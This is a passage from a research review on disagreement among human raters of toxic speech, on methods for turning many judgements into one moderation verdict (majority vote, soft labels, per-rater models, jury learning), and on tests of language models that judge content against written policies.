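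Schouten and colleagues then had the English raters review their disagreements and sort them by cause. The raters had described what each comment implied by answering separate questions, such as whom it targeted and whether it concerned behaviour or character. Depending on the question, they had given identical answers for between 34% and 82% of the comments. After they corrected their errors and set aside cases where different answers were all right, they agreed at least 72% of the time on every question. In one of the cases set aside, one rater thought a comment about an earthquake in Turkey was about harm to Muslim Turks, and another thought it was about President Erdoğan's conduct; both were correct. Most of the remaining disagreements came from different but defensible interpretations.

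This analysis covers only 47 of the 499 English comments, and the raters had already agreed that all 47 were toxic. It therefore explains why people describe the same offence differently, but does little to explain why they disagree about whether a comment is toxic at all. The raters were also judging their own work, and may have preferred calling a disagreement defensible to admitting a mistake.

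### A rater's own view or a given rule

Researchers can ask raters what they personally think of a message, or ask them to apply a rule someone else wrote. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, call these methods descriptive and prescriptive labelling. They tested the difference by randomly splitting 60 raters into three groups of 20 and giving every group the same 200 Twitter posts.

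| Question and instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Whether the post meets the criteria for hate speech, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| The same question, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Detailed guidelines removed most of the disagreement. Raters who had only a short definition disagreed no less than raters who gave their own view, and about much the same posts, so they were probably still relying on personal judgement. Sang and Stanton describe an earlier study with a similar result, in which raters who had read Twitter's definition of hateful conduct reached an alpha of only 0.29. An operator that gives raters a line such as "rude or disrespectful" is therefore likely to collect their own opinions, even if it meant them to apply a rule.

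The kappa of 0.78 shows that 20 people could apply the same guidelines consistently, not that they approved of them. If the guidelines are wrong, raters who follow them will agree on the wrong labels. Still, Röttger and colleagues point out that people can read written guidelines and object to them, which they cannot do with the private standards of anonymous raters.

A company that enforces a code of conduct needs prescriptive labels, because it has to train its system on what the code forbids. It can also use descriptive labels to learn which players will find the code too strict or too lenient. Röttger and colleagues criticise datasets whose makers never chose between the two methods, because the resulting labels are neither a proper survey of people's opinions nor a consistent application of one rule.

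### Raters' identities and beliefs

When raters give their own views, their backgrounds can affect the labels. Much of the research on this builds on *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019), which examined labels on tweets in African American English, a dialect common among African Americans but not limited to them. In one widely used collection of about 25,000 tweets, the more a tweet's vocabulary resembled the dialect, the more likely raters were to have labelled it "offensive" (a correlation of 0.42, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Among tweets that raters had considered inoffensive, a classifier trained on the collection labelled 46% of those in the dialect as offensive, compared with 9% of those in white-aligned English.

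Tweets in the two dialects might have differed in content, so the correlation alone does not prove that the raters were biased. To test for bias, Sap and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,351 tweets. They gave one group of raters no information about the author, told another the likely dialect, and encouraged a third to consider the author's likely race. When asked whether a tweet in African American English could offend anyone, raters answered "yes" 42.5% of the time without the information, 33.1% when they knew the dialect and 30.1% when they considered race. The share who found such tweets offensive to themselves fell from 26.9% to 18.0% when they considered race. Some of the original labels therefore depended on raters lacking this context. But the researchers acknowledge that raters, three-quarters of whom were white, may also have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced.

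*Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) reports two studies of which raters gave which labels. In the first, 641 Americans rated 15 posts and answered questionnaires about their beliefs. In the second, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six raters per post. In the first study, beliefs predicted ratings of anti-Black posts much better than race did. The more strongly raters denied racial inequality or resented minorities, the less offensive they found these posts (a correlation of −0.51). Conservative raters also found them less offensive (−0.37).

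Black raters gave the anti-Black posts an average offensiveness rating of 3.85 out of 5, and white raters gave them 3.59. This gap is 0.3 standard deviations (a measure of how widely individual ratings vary). If both groups' ratings follow bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen Black rater would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen white rater only about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no gap.

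The 2021 studies also changed the explanation for the labels on African American English. Sap and colleagues had expected white raters to find posts in the dialect more toxic, but found no difference between white and Black raters. In the second study, conservative raters and those with more traditional values found these posts more offensive. Röttger and colleagues cite the 2019 and 2021 papers as evidence that non-Black raters are more likely to call the dialect toxic, but the 2021 results contradict this.

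Kumar and colleagues estimated how personal traits affected the odds that someone would call a comment at least moderately toxic, holding other recorded traits equal. The odds are the probability of that answer divided by the probability of any other. If a person without a given trait would call 30% of comments toxic, someone who differed only in having that trait would call the following share toxic.

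| Trait | Change in odds | Share called toxic, starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Considers religion very important (compared with not important) | × 1.84 | 44% |
| Identifies as LGBTQ+ | × 1.64 | 41% |
| Has been a target of toxic content | × 1.48 | 39% |
| Belongs to a racial or ethnic minority | × 1.13 | 33% |
| Has seen others targeted | × 0.78 | 25% |

The effect of having been a target may be partly an artefact, because people reported whether they had been targets after rating the comments. Someone who had just marked many comments as toxic may have been more likely to remember similar treatment.

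Kumar and colleagues found no significant difference between conservatives and liberals, although politics mattered a good deal in the 2021 studies. Both results can be true if opposing differences cancel out across a large mixture of comments. Sap and colleagues found that conservative raters were more lenient towards anti-Black posts but stricter about swearing and African American English. An operator that compares only the groups' average strictness could therefore miss large differences over particular kinds of speech.

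Some researchers concentrate on speech about the groups they are studying. In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022) recruited raters aged 18 to 35 in the United States who identified as African American, as LGBTQ or as neither. The three pools labelled the same comments, many of which mentioned these groups. Their labels differed significantly for comments about identity, even though every rater had scored at least 75% on the same test. The researchers had left ambiguous examples about the two groups out of the test to avoid teaching raters a "right" answer to them.

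Most studies collect only a few labels per item, so it is hard to compare groups on any single case. In *DICES Dataset* (2023), Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues instead had 123 Americans judge the safety of the same 350 conversations between people and a chatbot. They removed 19 raters for poor work, which left 104 sets of ratings for each conversation. Everyone rated every conversation, so differences between groups could not come from having seen different material.

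Even with this design, which racial or ethnic group agreed most among themselves depended on the measure. Latine raters agreed most on a standard reliability measure, but white raters agreed most when measured by the share who chose the most popular answer. This problem applies to any study that ranks one group as more reliable than another. The people in these conversations were deliberately provoking a chatbot, so the results may not carry over to conduct between players.

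### Disagreement within the groups concerned

Goyal and colleagues suggested that people who belong to a targeted group are best placed to label speech about it. Chance and colleagues tested whether such people agree with each other about posts containing reclaimed slurs and, as noted earlier, found low overall agreement. They chose 100 posts for each of three slurs and had six to nine members of the relevant community label each set. All the raters came from networks for AI researchers, so they were more alike in education and knowledge of AI than most members of their communities.

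The raters agreed most about whether a use was derogatory, but alpha was still only between 0.19 and 0.33. For the kind of reclamation a post contained, such as pride or camaraderie, it was between 0.05 and 0.18. Two raters gave opposite labels to a post about wanting "a lemonade moment" because one thought it referred to Beyoncé and the other thought it was nonsense.

The researchers also tested whether raters disagreed because they did not know who had written a post. They asked each rater whether a moderation system should report the post as hate speech if its author belonged to the community, and whether it should if the author did not. When raters assumed that the author was a member, alpha was still between 0.17 and 0.20, close to the 0.20 that Röttger and colleagues found for raters giving their own views on hateful posts. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different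 posts, but it gives no sign that raters agree more when they assume the author is a member.

When raters assumed that the author was an outsider, alpha was about 0.25 for two of the slurs and −0.06 for the n-word. Raters may still have mostly agreed about the n-word. Alpha can fall to zero even when almost everyone gives the same answer, if the few exceptions are scattered, as with the two raters who never flagged the same message.

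Interviews with seven of the raters suggest why members of one community disagree. One trans interviewee did not reclaim the f-word because they associated its reclamation mainly with cisgender gay men. Interviewees also described how college, social media, a change of community or learning a word's history had changed their view of a slur. Seven interviews are too few to show how common any of these views are. But an operator that excluded community members because they disagree with one another would lose knowledge that outsiders may not have.

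### Careless work or different thresholds

A sceptic could attribute much of this disagreement to careless work. Raters often earn little per item, and some rush. Zhang and colleagues describe raters who scan for swear words instead of reading, and others who claim to live in the United States to get better-paid tasks and then misunderstand American slang. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 raters, 15% of their pool.

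Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, tested this objection on HateXplain, a public set of 20,148 posts. Three crowd workers had labelled each post "hate speech", "offensive" or "normal" and highlighted the words that led to their choice. The workers disagreed on 48.7% of the 15,383 training posts. The paper also examines 950 disputed posts from the test set. On 405 of these (42.6%), no worker chose "normal", so they disagreed only about how bad the post was.

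Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that disagreement concentrates at the boundary between hate speech and offensive speech. They found that workers disagreed about 67.9% of the posts with a majority label of "offensive", compared with 50.5% for "hate speech" and 35.5% for "normal". But "offensive" is the middle category, so raters can err in either direction, and some of the extra disagreement would appear even if all errors were random. In 57.4% of disputed posts, at least one worker saw nothing hateful or offensive. Those cases are more troubling for a system that issues sanctions, because the workers disagreed about whether there was anything to punish.

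The highlighted words give some evidence against carelessness as the cause of disagreement. If workers disagreed because one of them had misread the post, they should have highlighted different words. Muhumuza and colleagues measured overlap as the number of words both workers highlighted divided by the number at least one of them did. In the posts at the boundary, the average overlap was 0.59 for pairs who chose different labels and 0.57 for pairs who chose the same one, which is not a significant difference. Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words and still disagreed.

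This makes it unlikely that the workers were looking at different parts of the post, but they could still have been careless. Two people who only scan for slurs would highlight the same slur and might then choose between "hate speech" and "offensive" almost at random. The researchers acknowledge that with three workers per post they cannot tell differences in the workers' thresholds from noise.

The experiment by Röttger and colleagues provides stronger evidence. Suppose every post had one correct label and raters differed only because each made independent mistakes at a rate *e*. Two raters would disagree when exactly one of them was wrong, which has probability 2*e*(1 − *e*). The raters with detailed guidelines disagreed 6.3% of the time, which would require an error rate of about 3%. Those who gave their own views disagreed 26.1% of the time, which would require an error rate of about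 15%. The researchers assigned people to the groups at random, so it is hard to see why one group would be about five times as careless. Detailed guidelines may have made people read more carefully, but probably not by that much.

Random clicking can't explain the correlation between raters' racist beliefs and their ratings of anti-Black posts, because it would weaken that correlation. Some raters giving high scores to everything can't explain the disagreement either, because conservative raters were more lenient about some kinds of post and stricter about others.

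Some common checks for careless raters also remove sincere ones. Aroyo and colleagues excluded people who worked suspiciously fast and people who gave every conversation the same label. Speed is reasonable evidence of carelessness, but giving the same label throughout is weaker evidence, since some people's views lead them to the same answer every time. Kumar and colleagues found that 30% of their participants would never remove a comment from a platform, and some of these people had rated at least one comment as extremely toxic. If an operator discards everyone who never votes for removal, its labels will make the community look more willing to punish than it is.

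A better check is to show raters some of the same messages again a few weeks later. Raters who click at random will often contradict their earlier answers, while those with settled views will mostly repeat them. The check is imperfect because people change their minds. Zhang and colleagues note that even an attentive rater may waver over a borderline comment, and they knew of no research on how much disagreement this wavering causes.

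Operators can also ask raters to record which part of the guidelines they applied to each message, as *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes. Most projects keep only the final label, so nobody can later tell how a rater arrived at it. If one rater marks "nice shot", written after a missed shot, as a violation under a rule against mockery, and another finds no rule that covers it, the operator can make the rule clearer. If both raters cite the rule against mockery, have seen the missed shot and still disagree after a second look, the community itself probably disagrees about the case.

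## Model experiments: what happens when many judgements become one verdict

Players who have read the same rule and heard the same recording can still disagree about whether a remark deserves a mute, but the system has to act on one answer. Engineers can merge the raters' judgements before training a model, keep them separate until the model has made its predictions, or choose whose judgements count.

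Suppose a pool of raters judges the remark "You are garbage, go back to the tutorial". Experienced players (group A) make up 80% of the pool, and 20% of them would punish the remark. Newcomers (group B) make up the other 20%, and 90% of them would punish it. Across the whole pool, 34% would punish it (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.9).

### Majority vote

In the usual method, several raters label each message, and the label that most of them chose becomes the message's only label. Engineers then train the classifier on it as if everyone had agreed. If each of five raters would punish the remark with probability *p*, the chance that at least three of them do so is

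10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵.

Five raters drawn at random from the whole pool (*p* = 0.34) condemn the remark about 22% of the time. Five experienced players condemn it about 6% of the time, and five newcomers about 99% of the time.

If the remark appears twice in the training data and different raters judge each copy, the two copies get different labels about a third of the time (2 × 0.22 × 0.78). Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, warn that such contradictions add noise to training, even when each rater is consistent. Larger panels reduce the noise, and a majority of 101 random raters would condemn the remark less than once in a thousand tries. But the labels would then almost never reflect the view of the newcomers, nine in ten of whom want the remark punished.

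*The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on labelling, concludes that majority voting typically favours a Western, white and male perspective. Majority voting puts any group that is outnumbered among the raters at a disadvantage, even if most of the players belong to that group.

### Measuring a classifier against individuals

Engineers usually test a classifier on merged labels too. A classifier that always gives the majority's answer then gets a perfect score, even though 34% of the pool disagree with its verdict on the remark. Some of that 34% may have misread the remark or clicked the wrong button. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for separating such slips from stable disagreement.

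They define a rater's "primary label" as the one the rater would give most often if they judged the same message many times without remembering their earlier answers. To estimate it, they use raters who happened to label the same message twice. Let *r* be the share of these pairs in which the rater contradicts themselves, and let *f* be the chance that any one answer departs from the primary label. Two answers differ when exactly one of them departs, so for a yes-or-no question

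*r* = 2*f*(1 − *f*), which gives *f* = (1 − √(1 − 2*r*))/2.

Few raters see any particular message twice, so the researchers pool messages that divide raters to a similar degree. They then correct the observed share of "punish" labels, *p*, to estimate the share of people whose primary label is "punish":

*p*\* = (*p* − *f*)/(1 − 2*f*).

Finally, they draw new test labels from these corrected shares and score the classifier against each one.

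If raters contradict themselves about the remark 18% of the time, *f* is 10%, and correcting for this noise lowers the share who would punish it from 34% to 30%. A classifier with a perfect score on merged labels would then agree with 70% of people's settled opinions. If both groups slip equally often, the same correction widens the gap between them, lowering the experienced players' share from 20% to 12.5% and raising the newcomers' share from 90% to 100%.

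Gordon and colleagues applied the method to 1.8 million comments released by Jigsaw, with about 100,000 repeated labels. The average *f* was 12%. They tested a popular classifier design by its ROC AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random toxic comment above a random harmless one (0.5 for guessing, 1 for perfect ranking). The classifier scored 0.97 against merged labels but 0.73 against individuals' primary labels, and the share of "toxic" judgements it caught fell from 83% to 50%.

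Better training could hardly have helped, because a hypothetical classifier that always gave the majority's answer also scored 0.73. In a task where people sort photographs into ten kinds of object, the majority's answer still matched 91% of primary labels.

Inconsistent raters account for little of the gap. The imaginary classifier scored 0.70 with every slip left in the test labels, and removing them raised its score by only about 0.04. The size of this correction is uncertain. Estimating slips from patterns among similar raters instead gave a score of 0.81. When the researchers checked their method on comments that some raters had labelled at least three times, it removed about 27% of the error in accuracy and 36% of the error in ROC AUC. Their method may also make people look less satisfied than they are, since it counts a verdict as wrong for anyone who usually gives the other answer,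 even if they would have accepted either.

### Equally accurate models that reach different verdicts

Two classifiers can have the same accuracy but make their mistakes on different people. In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) trained the same toxicity model 40 times on the same data, changing only the random seed, which determines the model's starting values and the order in which it sees the examples. They discarded five versions that performed worse than a public reference model and compared the other 35 on texts from four datasets.

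The 35 models gave conflicting verdicts on 34% of the texts. Twenty models of a second design, trained on Jigsaw's data, did so on 24%. These percentages rise with the number of models compared, because one differing verdict is enough for a text to count as a conflict. For an operator that retrains its system once, the more relevant figure is how often two randomly chosen models disagree, which was 8.3% for the first design and 6.9% for the second.

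The models disagreed more on texts that had divided human raters, but they also disagreed on some that the raters had judged unanimously, so training had itself added inconsistency. The first design's models gave conflicting verdicts more often on anti-LGBTQ texts (about 35%) than on texts attacking women or men (about 30%).

Many of the texts came from collections designed to be difficult for classifiers, so the rates would probably be lower for ordinary game chat. But a player cannot find out whether a mute depended on the seed, because that would mean comparing the deployed model with others the operator never deployed. Gomez and colleagues compare this to a judge who secretly flips a coin. Operators could reduce the randomness by training several models and using their majority verdict. On a typical disputed text, about 86% of the first design's models agreed, so a panel of them would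 give the same answer more reliably than a single model, though that answer could still be consistently wrong by the newcomers' standard.

### Soft labels

Soft labels record the share of raters who chose each answer. With enough raters, the remark gets a label of 0.34 instead of the 0 it would get from majority voting, and training pushes the model's output for such remarks towards that share. If engineers instead use majority votes of five random raters, training pushes the output towards about 0.22, so the model learns to treat the remark as less disputed than it is.

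Muhumuza and colleagues compared the two kinds of training on the HateXplain posts. A post with two votes for "hate speech" and one for "offensive" had a soft label of 0.67 for "hate speech", 0.33 for "offensive" and 0 for "normal". Both models matched the majority label on about 80% of the posts that raters agreed about and 58% of the disputed ones. On posts that split raters between "hate speech" and "offensive", the soft-label model was somewhat less confident in its errors, with an average confidence of 0.65 compared with 0.71 for the other model.

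The researchers conclude that soft labels do not solve the problem, but accuracy against a majority label is a poor test of them. A majority of three raters drawn at random from the example pool would condemn the remark 27% of the time, so even a model that knew everyone's opinion could predict the majority label correctly at most 73% of the time.

A fairer test is to score the predicted shares, as the Learning With Disagreements (LeWiDi) competitions do. The 2021 competition covered language and image tasks, and the 2023 one focused on hate speech, misogyny and offensive language. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports results for irony, sarcasm, paraphrases and logical inference, so the latest evidence bears on toxicity only indirectly. On irony in nine languages, the best system's predicted share was off by about 21 percentage points on average,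 compared with about 26 points when every item was given the same typical distribution.

Even with better predictions, an operator would still have to decide on a verdict. A share of 0.34 could mean that about a third of experienced players and a third of newcomers object, or that a few experienced players and nearly all newcomers do. An operator might want to treat those cases differently, but the soft label is the same.

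### Predicting each rater separately

Davani and colleagues trained a model to predict each rater's labels separately. A shared part of the model turns a post into a list of numbers that represents its content. Each rater then has a small output layer, called a head, which learns only from that rater's labels. For a new post, each head predicts its rater's label, and the majority prediction becomes the verdict.

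They tested this on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, which 18 raters had labelled for hate speech, with about three raters per post. The table compares the results with those of an ordinary model trained on majority labels. "Correct flags" is the share of flagged posts that a majority of raters had labelled hateful. "Hateful posts caught" is the share of all posts labelled hateful by a majority that the model flagged. F1 combines the two into one score.

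| Model | Correct flags | Hateful posts caught | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on majority labels | 50% | 69% | 57.3 |
| Separate head for each rater | 59% | 60% | 59.5 |

F1 rose only slightly, but the kind of error changed. If the operator's standard is the raters' majority, the model with separate heads would cause fewer wrongful sanctions and miss more violations. Training it took 22 minutes, compared with 21 for the ordinary model. On six tasks about recognising emotions, the results were mixed, and most of the differences could be due to chance.

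The heads were more useful for finding disputed cases. Davani and colleagues measured disagreement among the predictions as *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of heads that predict "hateful". This measure runs from 0, when all heads agree, to 0.25, when they split evenly. It averaged 0.05 when the model matched the majority label and 0.17 when it did not, and it tracked human disagreement better than the ordinary model's confidence did. If the heads reproduce the split in the example pool, 34% of them predict "hateful", so the majority verdict is not to punish the remark, the same as with merged labels. But their disagreement is 0.34 × 0.66, or 0.22, which is high enough to justify sending the case to a person.

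Muhumuza and colleagues got worse results from separate heads on HateXplain. Their model matched the majority label on 54.5% of disputed posts, compared with 57.9% for ordinary training. On disputed posts with a majority label of "offensive", separate heads lowered the figure from 45% to 25%. But when the model was wrong about posts on the boundary between "hate speech" and "offensive", its average confidence was only 0.50, so an operator could more easily have caught those errors.

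The amount of data may explain much of the difference. The Gab raters had labelled about 4,800 posts each on average, whereas Muhumuza and colleagues gave a head to anyone who had labelled at least 50. They also averaged the heads' probabilities instead of counting votes. Davani and colleagues had trouble with sparse labels too. On the emotion tasks, their model did better after they removed raters with fewer than 1,000 labels. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) takes an intermediate approach by modelling clusters of raters who tend to agree, which lets raters with few labels share data.

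The two highest-ranked LeWiDi teams in 2025 gave a language model examples of how a particular rater had labelled earlier items. The winning team found that these examples improved its predictions a lot, while the rater's age, gender and similar details added almost nothing. Another team, which used a smaller model, did benefit from information about raters' nationality and ethnicity. The three highest-ranked systems predicted each rater's label first, then added up the predictions to estimate the share of raters choosing each label.

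Predicting individual raters' labels remains difficult. The winning team got 29% of individual irony labels wrong, compared with 32% for always guessing the most common label, and no other team did significantly better than that guess. Every rater in the test had appeared in the training data, so the competition did not show how well such systems predict the labels of people who are not in that data, such as most of a game's players.

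### Jury learning

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets the operator choose whose judgements determine the verdict, whereas the methods above leave that to whoever happened to label the data. The operator fills a fixed number of seats, usually 12, with descriptions such as "woman" or "Black conservative". The system finds raters in the training data who match each description, predicts how they would judge the new message and combines the predictions. It repeats this with many juries that fit the same descriptions and uses the median jury's decision as the verdict.

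With five seats, the operator's choice decides the example case.

| Experienced players | Newcomers | Juries that condemn the remark | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 6% | No punishment |
| 4 | 1 | 17% | No punishment |
| 3 | 2 | 41% | No punishment |
| 2 | 3 | 82% | Punishment |
| 1 | 4 | 96% | Punishment |
| 0 | 5 | 99% | Punishment |

Reassigning one seat, so that the jury has three newcomers instead of two, reverses the verdict. The system can search for the jury that reverses the verdict with the fewest changes, which Gordon and colleagues call a "counterfactual jury". The operator can also vary the jury by subject, for example by adding women when a comment concerns women's issues.

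To predict each juror's ratings, the researchers combined a language model with the kind of software that recommends films. The combined model learns from the text of a comment, each rater's groups and each rater's past labels. They trained it on comments that Kumar and colleagues had collected and tested it on comments left out of the training. On the five-point toxicity scale, an ordinary classifier missed individual ratings by 0.90 points on average. A version that used the raters' groups but not their past labels missed by 0.81, and the full model by 0.61. For Black raters, the full model reduced the average error from 1.12 to 0.65.

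The researchers then asked 18 people who moderate communities on Discord, Reddit or Twitch to design juries for an imaginary platform, and analysed the juries of 16. These juries had 2.9 times as many non-white members as the original rater pool and 31.5 times as many non-binary members. On average, their verdicts differed from an ordinary classifier's on about 14% of comments. For the comments whose verdicts changed, 46% of pairs of raters had disagreed, compared with 37% for the rest.

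Some of the 14% of verdicts that changed might have done so even if the moderators had kept the original mix of raters, because the jury system also predicted ratings more accurately than the classifier it was compared with. The moderators also had to fill seats on the form by race, gender and politics, which may have encouraged them to balance those traits. The experiment shows that a different jury can change a noticeable share of verdicts, but not that the new verdicts were better.

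### Who should choose the jury?

An operator can get the remark punished by giving newcomers three of the five seats, or allowed by giving them two. Jury learning implements either choice but does not justify it. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that an operator who picks racist jurors will get a racist model. They also warn that a platform could use a simulated jury to avoid taking a position and escape blame for its decisions.

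Gordon and colleagues defend their approach by arguing that every classifier trained on people's labels already has an implicit jury. In the data they used, that jury was 74% white, and nobody had chosen that proportion as the right one for judging conduct. An operator that fills the jury seats deliberately must at least write the proportions down. Gordon and colleagues recommend publishing them, along with a tool that lets anyone try a different jury. They compare this with the right of parties in American courts to object when the other side removes jurors for forbidden reasons.

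This is a good reply to anyone who thinks majority voting is neutral, but only if the operator publishes the jury's makeup. A muted player learns no more from a secret jury than from a secret set of merged labels. Even if the list of seats is published, a player who reads "three newcomers" may learn little about which newcomers' views the system uses. Knowing raters' groups reduced the prediction error only from 0.90 to 0.81, while knowing their own past labels reduced it to 0.61. An operator would be more open if it also published the jury's verdicts on sample remarks, so that players could object to them.

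Simulated jurors cannot explain or reconsider a verdict. In the League of Legends Tribunal, players voted on actual reports, but a simulated juror is a prediction about someone who may have labelled only 20 comments. An operator cannot avoid the choice by appointing experts either. Dutta, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Modeling Subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in Toxic Comment Identification*, had two panels of experienced raters judge the same 50 comments. Agreement (alpha) was only 0.27 among the six people with at least five years' experience of subjective labelling, and 0.40 among the four with one year's experience. The panels were small, but their results do not suggest that experience leads people to a common standard.

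An operator can still try different juries to see which verdicts depend on the mix of jurors. Suppose 95% of experienced players and 99% of newcomers would punish a threat to come to someone's house. Any mix of five jurors would then condemn it more than 99% of the time, so the operator could automate that sanction without first deciding which group's view should prevail. The "garbage" remark should go to a person, who will still need a reason for siding with one group over the other.

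## Tests of language models that judge conduct by a written policy

The models in those experiments learned a norm mostly from labels, so an operator that wanted a different norm had to collect new labels or choose other raters. An operator that uses a policy prompt can change the norm by adding a sentence, for example to side with the newcomers about the remark "You are garbage, go back to the tutorial". Several experiments published in 2026 tested how closely the models' verdicts follow the written policy.

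### How a policy prompt works

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a classifier trained on labels has to infer the rule behind them from what the forbidden examples have in common. The gpt-oss-safeguard models, which anyone can download and run, instead take a policy and a text as two separate inputs and return a conclusion with the reasoning behind it. OpenAI first developed this approach for an internal tool, which it trained by rewarding verdicts that matched those of human experts. Human judgements therefore still shape how such a model reads a policy.

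OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends dividing a policy prompt into four parts. An operator could fill them in like this for the voice channel shared by two friends and a stranger.

| Part | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Instruction | Answer 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, name the clause and give a short reason |
| Definitions | An insult belittles a person, not a play |
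| Criteria | (a) Insults aimed at strangers violate the rule. (b) Insults between friends are allowed. |
| Examples | "Terrible shot": 0. "You are useless, uninstall", said to a stranger: 1. |

Clause (b) allows the "garbage" remark. If the operator adds "unless a stranger can hear them", the remark becomes a violation, and the model doesn't need retraining. With a trained classifier, the operator would have to find the examples of banter in the training data, work out who was listening in each, have raters relabel them and retrain the classifier. The edit makes some old test answers wrong, so the operator still needs newly labelled cases to check that the model follows the new clause. The operator also has to tell the model who was in the channel. The models read only text, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025), so the operator must transcribe any speech.

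The guide advises against words such as "generally" and "usually", and suggests sending ambiguous cases to a person. It recommends a policy length of 400 to 600 tokens (word fragments), or roughly 300 to 450 English words. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) counts 26,298 words in Meta's moderation policy. Someone who shortens a policy that much has to decide which distinctions to drop. Splitting the policy into many prompts keeps more of the distinctions but costs more to run.

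OpenAI acknowledges that gpt-oss-safeguard is slow and expensive to run on all content, and that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can outperform it. OpenAI deals with the speed and expense in its own systems by using small, fast classifiers to choose which content its internal tool reviews. In such a system, a message that the classifiers miss is never judged against the written policy.

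### When the rule changes but the content does not

A model can do well on an ordinary test while ignoring the policy, because most policies forbid much the same things. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests models on images that one policy allows and another forbids. For example, a medical service might allow a picture of a naked body that a family service would block. A model that calls everything a violation judges each image correctly under only one of the two policies.

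On a score out of 100 that rewards only correct changes of verdict, GPT-5.4 got 45.5, Gemini 3 Flash 50.6 and Llama Guard 4, a moderation model from Meta, 1.6. Song and colleagues then trained a small model on matched pairs. Let *s*₁ be the model's score for "violation" under the policy that forbids the image, and *s*₂ its score under the policy that allows it. Training added the penalty

max(0, *k* − (*s*₁ − *s*₂)),

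which disappears only when the first score exceeds the second by at least a margin *k*. The trained model reached 72.1 overall, and 70.4 on policies that were not in its training data. This suggests that models can learn to follow edits, at least for images.

In *GMP*, Dong, She and colleagues (2026) tested how more than 20 models, mostly from 2025, judge text under different rules. One of their four rule sets, for esports live chat, permits most insults and forbids only a few kinds of abuse, such as insults about gender. When GPT-4.1 applied the rules for shopping reviews, which forbid all insults, 72% of its flags were correct, compared with 51% under the esports rules. Dong and colleagues suggest that offensive words trigger a flag even where the rules permit them.

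The drop is weak evidence for this, though it may be true. Fewer texts violate the permissive rules, and that alone lowers the share of flags that are correct. If a model catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 20% of other texts, 82% of its flags are correct when half the texts are violations, and 53% when a fifth are. The paired images are better evidence, because only the policy differs between the two cases.

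### Bluesky's policy in different forms

Majumdar and colleagues tested models on 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky. They drew 1,000 posts at random, 1,000 that Bluesky's moderation service had labelled as harmful, 1,000 that resembled those but carried no label, and 1,000 from verified organisations. Two of the researchers judged every post by Bluesky's categories and agreed well (kappa = 0.81), and a third settled their disagreements.

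The models, which read both text and images, received the policy in up to three parts: short descriptions of the labels, the principles behind them, and detailed rules with exceptions. The detailed rules improved results the most, roughly halving the share of posts flagged and raising F1 by up to 25%. Bluesky does not publish the rules its human moderators use, so the researchers substituted those of Hive, a company whose software applies some of Bluesky's labels automatically. The experiment therefore only partly tests Bluesky's own policy.

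The table gives results for the random posts, with the researchers' judgements as the standard and F1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| System | Correct flags | Unsafe posts caught | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bluesky's own service | 100% | 12% | 0.22 |
| Gemini 3.5, full policy | 55% | 67% | 0.60 |
| Llama 4, full policy | 30% | 83% | 0.44 |
| Llama Guard 4, full policy | 16% | 50% | 0.24 |
| Llama Guard 4, its built-in policy | 9% | 42% | 0.14 |

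Majumdar and colleagues emphasise that Gemini's F1 is nearly three times that of Bluesky's service. But only 2.7% of the random posts, or about 27, were unsafe. On those figures, Gemini caught about 15 more unsafe posts than Bluesky's service but wrongly flagged about 15 acceptable ones, while Bluesky's wrongly flagged none. By the threshold rule, operators should prefer Gemini only if they consider a wrongful sanction less bad than a miss. With so few unsafe posts, a handful of different verdicts could change this comparison.

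Llama Guard 4 did worse than Llama 4, the general model Meta built it from, even when both had the same policy in their prompts. Training it to detect a fixed list of harms apparently made it less able to follow a different policy.

The researchers also tried Hart's other way of teaching a norm, by example. They gave the models ten posts for each label that Bluesky had applied, plus ten safe ones. With the most typical posts as examples, Gemini's F1 was 0.59, almost the same as with written rules. But Gemma 4, an open model from Google, took more than six times as long this way, because it had to process all the example images for every post.

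### Two readings of one policy

Gemma 4 and another open model, Qwen 3.5, usually chose the same label when they had the full policy. To examine the disagreements on posts Bluesky had labelled, the researchers asked each model for a short justification and the passages that supported it. For each model, they then ranked the policy's 177 rules by how often it cited them. The two rankings were more similar when the models agreed on a label (a correlation of 0.82) than when they disagreed (0.58). Some drop was inevitable, since a model that labels a post "porn" will rarely cite the definition of "sexual".

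The disagreements over whether a post broke any rule are more informative. When Gemma called a post rude and Qwen called it safe, Gemma tended to cite the definition of "rude", while Qwen tended to cite the exceptions. Both models had the same policy, but it did not specify how broadly the exceptions applied. Across all the posts Bluesky had labelled, Gemma never cited about half of the policy's rules, and neither model cited about 40% of them.

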